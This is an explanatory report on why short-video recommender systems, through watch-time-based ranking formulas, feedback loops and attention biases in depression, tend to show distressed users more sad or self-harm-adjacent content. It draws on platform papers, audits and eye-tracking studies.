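# Why video feeds read distressed users' watch time as interest in distressing content

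## How recommendation systems infer interest from behaviour

Short-video feeds such as TikTok's For You feed, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels play one video after another, mostly without the user choosing them. A recommender system, the software that selects and orders the items each user sees, relies on a record of what that user and others did before. Much of that record is watch time, which is how long a user plays a video, including replays. Watch time usually tracks interest well enough to make a good feed, but it works less well for people in low mood (sadness or depressive symptoms, with or without a diagnosis of depression). They tend to look longer at distressing content (sad, self-harm-related or negative body-image material), and a system that counts the extra seconds as interest shows them more of it.

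A teenager who feels low might open the app one evening and swipe past a dance clip and a football clip after a second or two each. She then watches all 35 seconds of a video about losing a friend and lets it play again, so the app logs about 70 seconds. She has not liked the video, followed its creator or searched for anything, but the next few batches of videos include more about loneliness and loss. She stops on some of those too, and each stop adds to the record. An 18-year-old student in the Philippines told Amnesty International that after one relatable sad video, "suddenly my whole 'For You' Page is sad".

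In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran automated accounts on TikTok and assigned one of them an interest in sadness and depression. Less than three minutes in, that account stopped at its fifteenth video, a 35-second sad clip, and played it twice, according to an excerpt in 9to5Mac. TikTok identified many of the accounts' interests within two hours. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports a test with three accounts in France, each with a stated age of 13. A researcher played every video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest. Within fifteen to twenty minutes, almost all the videos in the three feeds were about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Amnesty International acknowledges that real teenagers are less consistent than the researcher, so most of their feeds probably change no faster than these did.

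A video feed can show an unhappy thirteen-year-old more distressing videos without any employee deciding that it should, and without a rule to that effect in the software. Engineers choose a target that is reasonable for most people most of the time. Jonathan Stray, who researches recommender systems, told Tech Policy Press that ranking by engagement (clicks, likes, time spent and similar behaviour) keeps users over the long term and often makes a better product, because people do spend more of their time on things that matter to them. The same target can still produce a feed that a distressed user would not choose, largely because of how recommendation systems ordinarily work.

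### The stages of a recommender system

A large platform holds billions of videos and cannot run a detailed model over all of them each time somebody swipes, so it narrows them down in steps. *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a one-page primer from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which works on technology policy, lists four steps: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. TikTok gives a similar list in its introduction to its system, but counts prediction as a separate step.

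Moderation first removes videos that break the platform's rules. Candidate selection then quickly and roughly narrows down the rest. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), a study from inside one of China's largest short-video platforms, reports that this step reduces billions of videos to several million.

For each remaining candidate, models predict what the user would do with it. TikTok predicts, among other things, how likely the user is to like, share, finish or skip the video, mark it "Not interested", or spend a certain amount of time on it. The inputs are facts about the video, such as its length, soundtrack and hashtags, and about the user's past behaviour. The Chinese platform condenses that behaviour into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the preferences the system has inferred so far. The predictions also use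 other people's behaviour. If a stranger engaged with two videos that the teenager also engaged with, TikTok's system may predict that she will engage with a third that the stranger watched. The system can do this without labelling any of the three videos "sad", as long as the people who linger on one also linger on the others.

A platform combines the predictions into one score by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. A leaked TikTok formula has the same general shape. On the Chinese platform, business goals determine the weights. Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability of a like is multiplied by 10 and the predicted viewing time in seconds by 0.1. A comedy clip with a 10% chance of a like and 8 predicted seconds scores 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8. A video about grief with a 2% chance of a like and 30 predicted seconds scores 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.2, so it ranks higher even though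 the user is five times as likely to like the comedy clip.

The platform then orders the videos mostly by score. It may rearrange them before sending them out, for instance to avoid repetition, which can hold attention in the short term but spoil the experience in the long term. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar, and gives the example of two videos with the same sound. A check for shared sound would miss two videos that share only a mood. The Chinese platform sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone.

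The system then records whether the user watches or swipes. It uses this data to update the user's embedding and to train the models that make the predictions. This creates a feedback loop, because recommendations change the behaviour that the system uses to compute later recommendations.

Luo and colleagues observed this last step in an experiment. In spring 2022, the platform gave a small scoring boost, between one and five in the morning, to short videos in which celebrities kindly told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. It applied the boost to a random tenth of its users, and only until a reminder had appeared once in a user's feed. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. The researchers attribute this to some users enjoying celebrity videos that the system had rarely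 shown them, which led it to show them more. They inferred this from changes in what the feeds contained and how people used them, and the topic was celebrities, so the result does not carry over directly to sadness. It does show how little a video's purpose counts, since the platform made these clips to get people off the app but the data recorded only that people had watched them.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

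Researchers divide the behaviour that recommendation systems use into explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is direct input about what a user wants, such as a survey answer, a rating or a press on "Not interested". Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers preference without asking, such as watching, replaying or skipping. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) classes likes as implicit, while *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) classes them as explicit. The second usage suits this report better, because a like is a deliberate sign of approval and a replay may not be.

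Platforms have good reasons to rely on implicit feedback. *Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the case researchers had made by the early 2010s: behaviour provides more data than ratings, avoids the question of what three stars mean to different people, and reflects what users do rather than what they say. A full-screen feed provides even more data. A typical user of the platform in the sleep-reminder experiment receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or longer. Because the feed shows one video at a time, all 400 yield a measurement. A video also restarts if the user does nothing, so putting the phone down or staring at it can register as a replay.

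Explicit feedback is scarce by comparison, but it can have a strong effect. Kaplan and colleagues built automated TikTok accounts and a way to copy one account's viewing history to another, which let them test different behaviours from the same starting point. In one test, the shared history showed an interest in cooking. Accounts that kept watching cooking videos got a feed with 30.5% cooking. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped those videos and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not interested", about what an account with no history would see. The accounts that pressed the button had first watched each cooking video, which suggests that explicit rejection can outweigh the watch time that preceded it.

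That is encouraging for users who can't look away from something but want to see less of it. They first have to find the "Not interested" button, though, which TikTok keeps in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. The refusal also doesn't always last. In fifteen longer runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts went back to watching a topic they had earlier rejected. The topic returned in eleven runs where the earlier signal had been skipping and in five where it had been "Not interested". None of the topics was sadness, and automated accounts stick to one interest more consistently than people do.

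Some users manage their implicit feedback to steer what the feed shows next. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that several skipped quickly or clicked deliberately for this purpose. Users can only do this if they know that the feed responds to their behaviour. In late 2024, Amnesty International's French section commissioned a poll of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 in France. Almost half did not know that platforms personalise what they show, rising to 64% among those aged 13 to 15.

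### Proxies and reflective preferences

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers actually want. Video feeds cannot directly measure whether a video was worth a viewer's time, but they can easily measure how long the viewer watched, so they use predicted watch time as a proxy for value. This works as long as watch time and value rise and fall together.

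*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), written by Google engineers who work on YouTube Shorts, starts from the position that a recommender system can only infer preference, never observe it. A long watch can come from enjoyment, passive consumption or inattention. Three people who watch a long video to the end have identical watch times, even if one then scrolls on, one presses like and one presses dislike. The paper's model therefore estimates separately how much a person consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative.

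A reflective preference is what a person would choose for their feed after thinking about it calmly. A teenager who replays a video about loss at midnight might, the next morning, want fewer such videos, or she might want to keep them because they make her feel less alone. Her watch time is the same in both cases. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) concludes that platforms need data other than engagement, such as surveys, to learn what people prefer or aspire to over the long term.

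### Three kinds of distressing content

Public debate about these feeds often groups together posts that should be handled quite differently. Some break platform rules. The community guidelines that TikTok (2024) released that April, and has since replaced, barred posts that show or promote suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Under its policy *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders*, Meta, which owns Instagram, also removes posts that mock victims or survivors. When a feed contains such posts, moderation has failed, and the remedy is better detection.

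Platforms deliberately protect recovery and peer-support posts. In its *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy*, YouTube supports creators who discuss their own depression or self-harm, within limits. In *Suicide & self-harm*, TikTok supports members who share their experiences safely to raise awareness and find community support. Meta allows recovery posts but puts those with potentially upsetting images behind a warning screen and shows them only to adults. Removing all such posts would cut some distressed users off from people who understand them.

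Many permitted posts fall between these and may harm viewers who see a lot of them, such as melancholy clips, break-up videos, laments about loneliness, and dieting and fitness content. In December 2021 TikTok announced tests of ways to avoid recommending runs of such material, which it described as "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters" (quoted in Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection*, 2026). These posts are central to the problem of misread watch time because moderation judges videos one at a time, and none of these breaks the rules on its own. Whatever harm they do depends on how many arrive and in what order, both of which the recommender system determines.

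This distinction is central to a dispute over Amnesty International's research. After testing by hand, researchers copied parts of one account's viewing history to new automated accounts. When sad videos made up 4.9% of the history, they made up almost 13% of the recommendations that followed. The new accounts had not liked or shared anything. "They just watched it," researcher Piotr Sapiezynski said in Northeastern University's *TikTok still delivering self-harm and suicidal content in France, Northeastern research finds*. TikTok replied that the experiment ignored how real people use the app and that 95% of what the accounts saw had nothing to do with self-harm. Both sets of figures can be right, because TikTok was counting self-harm posts, while sad posts increased more. Together, the two reached 21.4% of recommendations in the highest case. The sample was small, with twelve automated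 accounts.

Whether such feeds cause self-harm is a separate question, and the mechanism does not depend on the answer. Test accounts have no moods, so they can show what a system recommends but not how it affects a person. A British coroner found that social media contributed to the death of Molly Russell, aged 14. About 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm. A Meta representative told the inquest that the content was "nuanced and complicated" and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online. A finding about one death cannot establish how these feeds affect users in general. People who are already distressed linger on distressing videos, so they would be among the heaviest viewers of such videos even if the videos had no effect on them.

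## How watch time became the main ranking signal in full-screen video feeds

### From a page of thumbnails to one video at a time

Before full-screen feeds became common, most video sites showed a page of thumbnails, and some apps still do. In 2022 Kuaishou, one of China's largest short-video apps, used both layouts. *KuaiRand* (2022), a paper that introduced a public dataset from the app, describes a main screen with two columns of thumbnails and a second, full-screen layout in which viewing time "becomes an important signal" of satisfaction. On the main screen, the user chooses from several visible videos, so each tap gives the app some information about the videos they passed over as well as the one they picked.

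A full-screen feed starts playing the first video without the user choosing it. The app times each video until the user swipes to the next.

*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) explains why Gulevskaia, Trapeznikov and colleagues, who build recommendation models at the Russian social network VK, use watch time. A click tells them little when every video starts by itself, and watch time is much more plentiful than likes, comments and shares.

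Users generate far more watch times than likes. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) collected viewing histories from 100 TikTok users, who saw an average of 332 videos a day. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found that users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of the videos they saw, and those with the least personalised liked 3%. The studies covered different users, but together they suggest roughly 10 to 46 likes a day, compared with 332 watch times.

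The full-screen layout also makes users who do nothing appear strongly interested, because the video keeps playing. They have to act to show that they aren't interested, whereas on a page of thumbnails they can just not choose a video.

### The "TikTok Algo 101" document

In June 2020 TikTok said publicly that it treated watching a video from beginning to end, sharing it, and following its creator as strong signals, according to Tech Brew's *TikTok tells us more about “the algorithm”* (2020). A document leaked the following year shows how the company combined such signals.

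Engineers in Beijing wrote "TikTok Algo 101" to explain the recommender system to non-technical colleagues. Someone who had permission to read the document but not to share it gave it to the New York Times, and columnist Ben Smith described it in *How TikTok reads your mind* in December 2021. Gizmodo reported that a TikTok spokesperson confirmed the document was authentic. The engineers listed four goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". To gain more daily users, the company optimised for retention (whether users come back) and time spent on the app.

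The document includes a formula for scoring videos, which We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, reproduced from the Times. With brackets added, it reads:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P most likely stands for a predicted probability, E for an expected amount and V for the value that TikTok assigns to each outcome. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same interpretation.

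Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, has since described its own system in similar terms on a website about its algorithm. The website launched on March 30, 2025, after years of concern that the algorithm narrows what people see (TechNode, 2025). According to Pandaily's summary, Douyin calculates a video's priority by multiplying the predicted probability of an action, such as watching to the end, by the value of that action. Douyin stressed that the calculation links behaviour to features of videos without any real understanding of them.

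The leaked formula simplifies an old system. The engineers wrote that the real equation was much more complicated but followed the same logic. TikTok now lists many more predictions, such as whether a viewer will follow the creator or tap the soundtrack. It has not published the weights, so the ones in the example below are invented.

| Prediction | Weight | Comedy clip | Sad clip |
|---|---|---|---|
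| Probability of a like | 5 | 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 | 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 |
| Probability of a comment | 10 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 |
| Expected seconds of viewing | 1 | 12 × 1 = 12.00 | 27 × 1 = 27.00 |
| Probability of a play | 1 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
| **Score** | | **13.55** | **28.10** |

The sad clip scores more than twice as high despite attracting fewer likes. Nearly all of both scores comes from viewing time, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a viewing can last dozens of seconds. With the other weights unchanged, a like would have to be worth about 187 points, or just over three minutes of viewing, for the comedy clip to match the sad clip's score. A platform could choose such weights, so the formula allows watch time to dominate but does not prove that it did at TikTok.

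The engineers also saw that applying the formula to one video at a time could fill a feed with the same kind of video, and that a bored user would close the app. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm* describes two additions they proposed: a value for having seen the same creator before, and a negative value for having already seen the same tag that day. They also mentioned dispersal, which means spacing out similar videos. By 2021, then, TikTok's engineers were treating repetition as a threat to retention, but a user who kept watching one sad video after another would not have looked bored.

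The person who leaked the document worried about this kind of user. In a passage quoted in Servindi's *Leaked TikTok document exposes 'sad' secret to addictive feeds*, the Times reported that the leaker was disturbed by the app's push towards "'sad' content that could induce self-harm". Servindi's article presents this push as something the document revealed. But the published formula has no term for sadness, so it would raise sad videos only for users whose predicted behaviour gave those videos high scores.

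The formula is also ordinary. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the Times, called the system "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" (quoted in FlowingData, 2021). He attributed TikTok's advantage to huge amounts of data and highly engaged users. If he is right, other feeds with the same layout and similar goals could easily have the same problem.

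### Predicting how long someone will watch

To calculate the playtime term, the system has to estimate how long a user will watch a video they have not seen. Engineers train a model on past viewings, adjusting it until its estimates come close to the recorded watch times.

In 2016 YouTube engineers published an influential way to do this for pages of thumbnails, where most videos get no click. *Beyond a Scalar* (2026), which still uses the method for comparison, describes it as a "logistic objective weighted by watch time". A logistic model normally estimates the odds of a click, or the number of clicks divided by the number of non-clicks. YouTube's version counts each click once for every second of viewing that followed.

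Suppose a site shows a thumbnail 100 times, and 10 people click on it and watch for a total of 600 seconds. Each click counts once for every second watched, so the clicks count as 600 and the 90 non-clicks count as 90. The odds are then 600 ÷ 90, or about 6.7, which is close to the true average of 6 seconds watched per showing. Because the odds estimate watch time, a video with a misleading thumbnail gets little credit if people click and soon leave.

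The shortcut works only when clicks are rare. Suppose a full-screen feed shows a video 100 times, 95 of those count as plays, and people watch for 950 seconds in total. The odds are then 950 ÷ 5 = 190, while the true average is 9.5 seconds. Gulevskaia and colleagues note that the click labels the method needs are missing or unreliable when videos start automatically.

Models for short-video feeds therefore usually predict the seconds themselves. A single average hides a lot, though. Many viewings end almost at once, some stop partway, others cluster around the full length of the video, and a few run past it because the video repeats. VK's model first estimates the probability that a user will skip quickly, and then the likely lengths of a viewing that is not a quick skip. Its expected watch time is:

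(probability of a skip × average length of a skip) + (probability of no skip × average length of other viewings)

The average watch times of 12 and 27 seconds in the earlier example could arise like this. Both clips last 30 seconds, and people who skip do so after 3 seconds on average. Half of viewers skip the comedy clip, a quarter leave after 12 seconds and a quarter finish it, so the average is 1.5 + 3 + 7.5 = 12 seconds. Only a fifth skip the sad clip. Of the rest, nine in ten play it once and one in ten plays it twice, so the average is 0.6 + 0.8 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 60) = 27 seconds.

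Gulevskaia and colleagues interpret the skips as "lack of interest" and the longer viewings as "active engagement", though a longer viewing shows only that the person did not swipe. When VK tried the model on live users for a month and a half, session depth, a measure of how much people view per visit, rose by 9.26%.

These predictions are also rough. On VK's data, a simple model that predicts only average watch time ranked the longer-watched of two videos first about 71% of the time. Using TikTok histories, Masood and colleagues predicted with about 70% accuracy whether a user would watch more than a tenth of a video. Platforms have far more data than outside researchers. Even a modest advantage in the ranking can matter when a user sees hundreds of videos a day.

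### Video length and replays

Ranking videos by seconds watched favours long ones. Someone who gives up halfway through a 60-second video has still watched for three times as long as someone who finishes a 10-second video. Engineers call this duration bias. Kuaishou, for example, showed long videos more and more over 11 months in which it aimed to increase watch time, according to the platform's own figures in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022).

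Ranking by completion rate, the share of a video that people watch, favors short videos instead. The 10-second video now scores 100% and the 60-second video 50%, even though people watched the second for three times as long. One compromise is to count views that pass a threshold, such as the "long view" on Kuaishou's full-screen feed, which *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes as more than about 18 seconds, or a viewing to the end.

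Another approach is to compare each viewing with viewings of videos of similar length, so that long videos don't score higher merely for being long. *DVR* (2022) groups videos by length and calculates the average and standard deviation of watch time in each group. If people watch 30-second videos for 12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8, a 28-second viewing is two standard deviations above the average.

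Kuaishou has since made the comparison personal. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by the company's OneRec team, describes a system that generates recommendations with one large model instead of passing videos through separate selection and ranking steps. The team trains it partly on how people responded to earlier recommendations, and calculates that response as follows:

1. It sorts the videos in a user's history into groups of similar length.
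2. It finds the share of that user's earlier viewings in the group that were no longer than the new one. If 19 out of 20 were no longer, the score is 0.95.
3. In each batch of training data, it gives the top quarter of viewings a value of +1, unless the user reacted negatively to the video.
4. It gives videos with an explicit negative reaction, such as a "dislike", a value of −1, and ignores everything else.

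A video can therefore count as a success without a like, a comment or any other deliberate sign of approval. If a user usually swipes away from 30-second videos after 5 seconds but watches sad ones to the end, the sad videos would rank near the top of that user's own history and probably receive a +1. The method removes the advantage of long videos, but videos that a particular person finds hard to leave still have an advantage, and the method may even make that advantage easier to detect.

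The OneRec team also compared this kind of training with training on a reward model, a separate model that combines several goals into one score. On the main Kuaishou app, both versions beat the previous system:

| Change from the previous system | Trained on user responses | Trained on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.299% | +0.269% |
| Likes | +2.4% | +6.6% |
| Comments | +0.9% | +15.5% |

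The team calls time spent in the app "the most important metric" and says the pattern arises because it calculates user responses mainly from playing time. To keep the system simple, it used only the version with user responses in its main test, which ran on 5% of traffic for a week. Time in the app rose by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite, a slimmer version of the app. Likes and comments rose too, but the main test did not include an alternative that produced far more of them for almost the same amount of time.

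Replays increase all of these measures except those that cap a viewing at the length of the video. Platforms differ on whether they use a cap. *Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations* (2023), which used data from Kuaishou, defines watch time as the total seconds a user played a video. In the earlier example, a cap of 30 seconds would lower the sad clip's expected watch time from 27 seconds to 24.6, and its score from 28.10 to 25.70. If a user replays the clip, the cap would lower the recorded watch time from 60 seconds to 30.

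In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tested how replaying videos affected TikTok's feed in early 2025. Their automated accounts went through 250 videos in each of four sessions. Some accounts played videos with certain hashtags, on subjects such as food, pets and gaming, two or four times, and played all the others once. Playing the chosen videos twice had only a slightly stronger effect than playing them once, but playing them four times clearly increased the share of similar videos in the feed.

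In Amnesty International's test, two plays of each sad video were enough to fill a feed within twenty minutes, but the researcher skipped everything else, so the sad videos stood out much more. If TikTok compares viewings roughly as Kuaishou does, the contrast with a user's other viewings could matter more than the number of replays.

### What viewing histories reveal about TikTok's recommendations

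The leaked formula cannot show how much watching affects what TikTok recommends today, so researchers have tried to find out from real users' data. European law gives people the right to request the records a company holds about them, and TikTok users can donate theirs to researchers. These records include every video a person saw and when, but not how long they watched it. The gap between one video and the next gives a good estimate of watch time, unless the person put the phone down or left the app.

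Vombatkere and colleagues used records from 347 people and analysed the first 1,000 videos for the 220 who had seen at least that many. They counted a video as personalised if it had a clear link to the user's earlier behaviour, such as sharing a hashtag with a recent video that the user had liked or watched to the end. Some links arise by chance, so they also shuffled videos between users and counted the resulting links. Allowing for chance, they estimated that TikTok had personalised 30% to 50% of the videos.

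They then compared the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds with the quarter with the least:

| Average for each group | Most personalised | Least personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Videos from accounts the user followed | 30% | 2% |
| Videos the user liked | 14% | 3% |
| Share of each video watched | 93% | 84% |

Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that following and liking were the main drivers, and rated the influence of watching as medium. But their method may overstate the importance of likes and follows. It counts a video as personalised if it matches one the user liked, so people who like many videos will have more "personalised" videos even if TikTok ignores their likes. Both groups also watched most of each video on average, which leaves little difference to compare.

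Mosnar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their automated accounts: watching had the strongest effect, ahead of following and liking. But when they requested the accounts' data from TikTok, the watch histories were almost complete while most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because TikTok's website had not registered them. The recommender system may never have received those signals, so the test cannot establish whether watching has a stronger effect than liking or following. Even so, accounts that watched videos on certain topics for longer saw steadily more of those topics without liking or following anything.

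Masood and colleagues looked for the effect of a like in real users' histories. They used an AI model to turn about 2.65 million videos into numerical descriptions of their content, and compared each liked video with the videos before and after it. If a like quickly changed the feed, the videos after it should have been more similar to the liked video than the ones before it. They were slightly less similar, over the next 10, 50 or 100 videos, and the same was true of shares.

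This is good evidence against the common belief that a like changes the feed at once, but weaker evidence that likes do not matter. The researchers suggest that people may press like after several similar videos in a row, and the feed could then drift back to normal even if the like had some effect. A like could also influence recommendations days later. The researchers did not run the same comparison for watch time, so they cannot say which signal is stronger.

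A single like may well affect the feed more than a few extra seconds of watching. But every video a user sees produces a watch time, while users like relatively few, so watch time can shape more of the feed overall. No study of donated data has yet measured how much of the feed watch time shapes. The studies describe TikTok before new terms of service took effect in the United States on January 22, 2026, following the sale of its US business, and the American app may have changed since.

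Masood and colleagues' data are also somewhat reassuring about narrow feeds, because for most subjects, a feed that narrows one day tends to shift to other subjects soon after. On a typical day, users spent about half their viewing time on just five of the 100 types of video the researchers identified. By the next day, about four of those five had changed, and over six months a user's top five types accounted for only about a fifth of viewing time.

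Mental health videos may take longer to clear from a feed than videos on other topics. The Washington Post analysed 14.8 million videos from the histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users, and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the results in *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025). Reporters sorted the videos into topics by keywords in their transcripts and on-screen text. For each video, they counted how many of the 50 videos before it and the 50 after it were on the same topic, then compared the counts for videos that users skipped with those for videos they watched at least 90% of. On average, users had to skip 1.3 videos about cats or politics to cancel the effect of watching one in full, compared with 2.2 videos about mental health.

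TikTok called the method incomplete and said it does not "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". The Post could observe only what people did and saw, so other behaviour, such as searching for a diagnosis, may explain part of the difference. The Post's category also went well beyond distressing content and included cheerful videos about living with ADHD or autism. One woman in the article credits such videos with leading her to a diagnosis that improved her life, but afterwards she could not get them out of her feed by scrolling past them.

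The Post's figures do not explain why these videos are harder to remove. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the newspaper on a related project, suggested that mental health may be a topic "that a user only wants to engage with sometimes". Someone who skips such videos on good days but watches them to the end on bad ones would keep sending the system new signals to recommend them.

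## Why people in low mood look longer at sad content

### Noticing sad material and leaving it

If someone skips sad videos on good days but finishes them on bad ones, her attention works differently on the bad days. She might notice sad material sooner or take longer to look away from it. Psychologists call either tendency an attention bias.

On a page of thumbnails, both early attention and slowness to leave can affect what the app records. A viewer is more likely to click a sad thumbnail that catches her eye early, and she then watches for longer if she is slow to leave. In a full-screen feed, the app selects the video that fills the screen, so watch time mainly measures how slow she is to leave.

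Depression seems to affect how quickly people look away from sad content more than how quickly they notice it. Anxious people tend to look first at threatening pictures. People with depression don't reliably look first at sad ones, but they spend longer on them in total. Akram and colleagues (2020), in *Eye tracking and attentional bias for depressive internet memes in depression*, drew a similar conclusion from older studies of reaction times. Those studies mostly found a bias when words or pictures stayed on the screen for a second or more, and less often when they disappeared after half a second.

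In *Attentional disengagement predicts stress recovery in depression*, Sanchez, Vazquez and colleagues (2013) used an eye tracker to measure how quickly people could look away from an emotional face, which is fairly close to timing a swipe away from a video. Participants with depression took longer to look away from sad faces than participants who had never been depressed.

### What eye-tracking experiments found

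Most eye-tracking studies of depression use free viewing, in which participants look at a screen of pictures however they like while a camera records where they look and for how long. In *Aberrant attentional bias to sad faces in depression* (2020), Klawohn, Bruchnak and colleagues showed grids of sad and neutral faces to people with depression and people who had never had it. The never-depressed group looked longer at the neutral faces than the sad ones. The depressed group divided their time about evenly, so they spent longer on the sad faces than the other group did. The bias was stronger in depressed participants who had experienced childhood trauma or recent negative events.

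Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emotional stimulation processing characteristics in depression*, combined 14 free-viewing studies of 474 depressed and 693 healthy adults. The depressed participants looked at negative pictures for longer, by an average of 0.59 standard deviations. If viewing times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen depressed person would look longer than a randomly chosen healthy person about two times in three, so the two groups overlap considerably. Results also varied a good deal between studies, and the plausible range for the average effect is 0.27 to 0.91 standard deviations.

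Depressed participants' first look at a negative picture lasted about as long as the other group's. The extra time built up later, partly because they looked at the negative pictures more often. They also spent 0.71 standard deviations less time on positive pictures. In a video feed, this could matter as much as the extra time on negative ones, because leaving cheerful videos sooner makes a person's sad viewings stand out more, even if she watches sad videos no longer than anyone else.

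In *Attention Allocation for Dysphoric Information in Adults with Depression Symptoms*, McNamara, Shumake and Beevers (2025) report an experiment in which 129 students viewed 60 grids of 16 faces, half sad and half neutral, for ten seconds each. Students without symptoms spent about equal time on the two kinds of face. The researchers' statistical model predicts that someone with severe depression would spend an extra 0.2 seconds per grid on the sad faces. Over the ten-minute task, the gap between time spent on sad and neutral faces would be 11.8 seconds wider than for someone with no symptoms.

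The same model suggests that severely depressed students would not look at sad faces for longer than students without symptoms. For the start of the task, it predicts that a student without symptoms would look at each kind of face for about 3.7 seconds per grid, while a severely depressed student would look at the sad faces for about 3.2 seconds and the neutral ones for about 3.0. More depressed students looked at the faces less overall, though this decline narrowly missed statistical significance, and the drop was smaller for sad faces. A recommender system that compares each viewing with the same user's other viewings, as Kuaishou's does, could detect this pattern, but one that counts raw seconds might miss it.

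McNamara and colleagues repeated the task online with two more groups of students. The screen was blurred except for a small clear window that participants moved with the mouse. Among 79 students, those with more symptoms again spent relatively longer on sad faces, though the link was statistically significant on only one of two depression scales. Among 154 students, the researchers found no such link, and participants generally preferred neutral faces whatever their symptoms. The online groups were too small to detect a slight effect reliably, and few students in any of the groups had severe symptoms.

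### Reaction-time tasks

Before eye trackers were common, psychologists inferred attention from how fast people pressed a key. In the dot-probe task, a sad face and a neutral face appear side by side and then vanish, and a dot appears where one of them was. Someone who presses the key faster when the dot replaces the sad face was presumably already looking there.

Ren, Fan and Zhang (2026), in *Dual characteristics of attentional bias in depression*, pooled results from several tasks. The table below shows the differences between people with depression and the comparison group, again in standard deviations. A positive number means that people with depression paid more attention to the material.

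| Task | What participants do | Negative material | Positive material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-probe | React to a dot that replaces one of two items | 0.72 | −0.32 |
| Spatial cueing | React to a target that appears on the same side as an earlier item or on the other side | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Emotional Stroop | Name the colour of emotional words | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Visual search | Find one item among many | 0.13 | No estimate |
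| Free viewing | Look at pictures however they like | 0.47 | −0.50 |

The effect for negative material was about as large in people who reported symptoms on a questionnaire (0.43) as in patients with a clinical diagnosis (0.51). If that is right, the bias also occurs in people with undiagnosed low mood, and many people scrolling through a feed are probably in that group.

The dot-probe produced the largest effect in the table but has the most serious reliability problem. A reliable test gives a person roughly the same score each time. In *No Evidence of Reliability Across 36 Variations of the Emotional Dot-Probe Task*, Xu, Passell and colleagues (2024) gave different versions to 9,600 people, and none of the versions produced scores with reliability above zero. They used threatening pictures, so the result may not apply completely to sad ones. Still, random noise in a measure normally makes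 group differences look smaller, so such a large pooled effect is a little suspicious. Journals may have published striking results more readily than null ones. Viewing time was much more reliable in McNamara and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A second review, by Hur and colleagues, also found a clear negative bias on the dot-probe and none on the Stroop tasks. The team reviewed 87 studies but could pool only 19, according to *Adults with depression show a negative attentional bias* (Dolan, 2026). Peckham, McHugh and Otto reported much the same contrast between the tasks in 2010. Hur told Dolan that the result should not suggest people with depression are "simply 'wired' to fixate on negative things". Hur's review did not cover free viewing, so it neither supports nor contradicts the eye-tracking results.

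Studies of children are fewer, and they conflict. Buhl, Sfärlea and colleagues (2021), in *Biased Maintenance of Attention on Sad Faces in Clinically Depressed Youth*, tested children aged 9 to 14. Depressed children looked at sad faces longer than healthy children with a family history of depression did, but a reaction-time task showed no bias in any group. Harrison and Gibb (2015) also tracked depressed children's eyes and concluded that they may avoid sad faces. A child who avoids sad faces would swipe past sad videos faster than her friends, and her feed would presumably contain fewer of them.

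### Body dissatisfaction

People who are dissatisfied with their bodies also seem to look longer at low-fat bodies. *The effect of attention on body size adaptation and body dissatisfaction* notes that eye-tracking studies consistently find this pattern, while dot-probe studies give mixed results. The researchers also tried to train participants to attend to bodies of a particular size, but only one of six tests found a change in attention. They could not tell whether the training had failed or the dot-probe had been too unreliable to detect its effect.

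Another weakness of the dot-probe is that a fast reaction to a dot that replaces a thin body could mean either that the participant noticed the body quickly or that she was slow to look away from it, as *The relationship between body dissatisfaction and attentional bias to thin bodies* (2023) points out. Only slowness to look away would add watch time in a full-screen feed.

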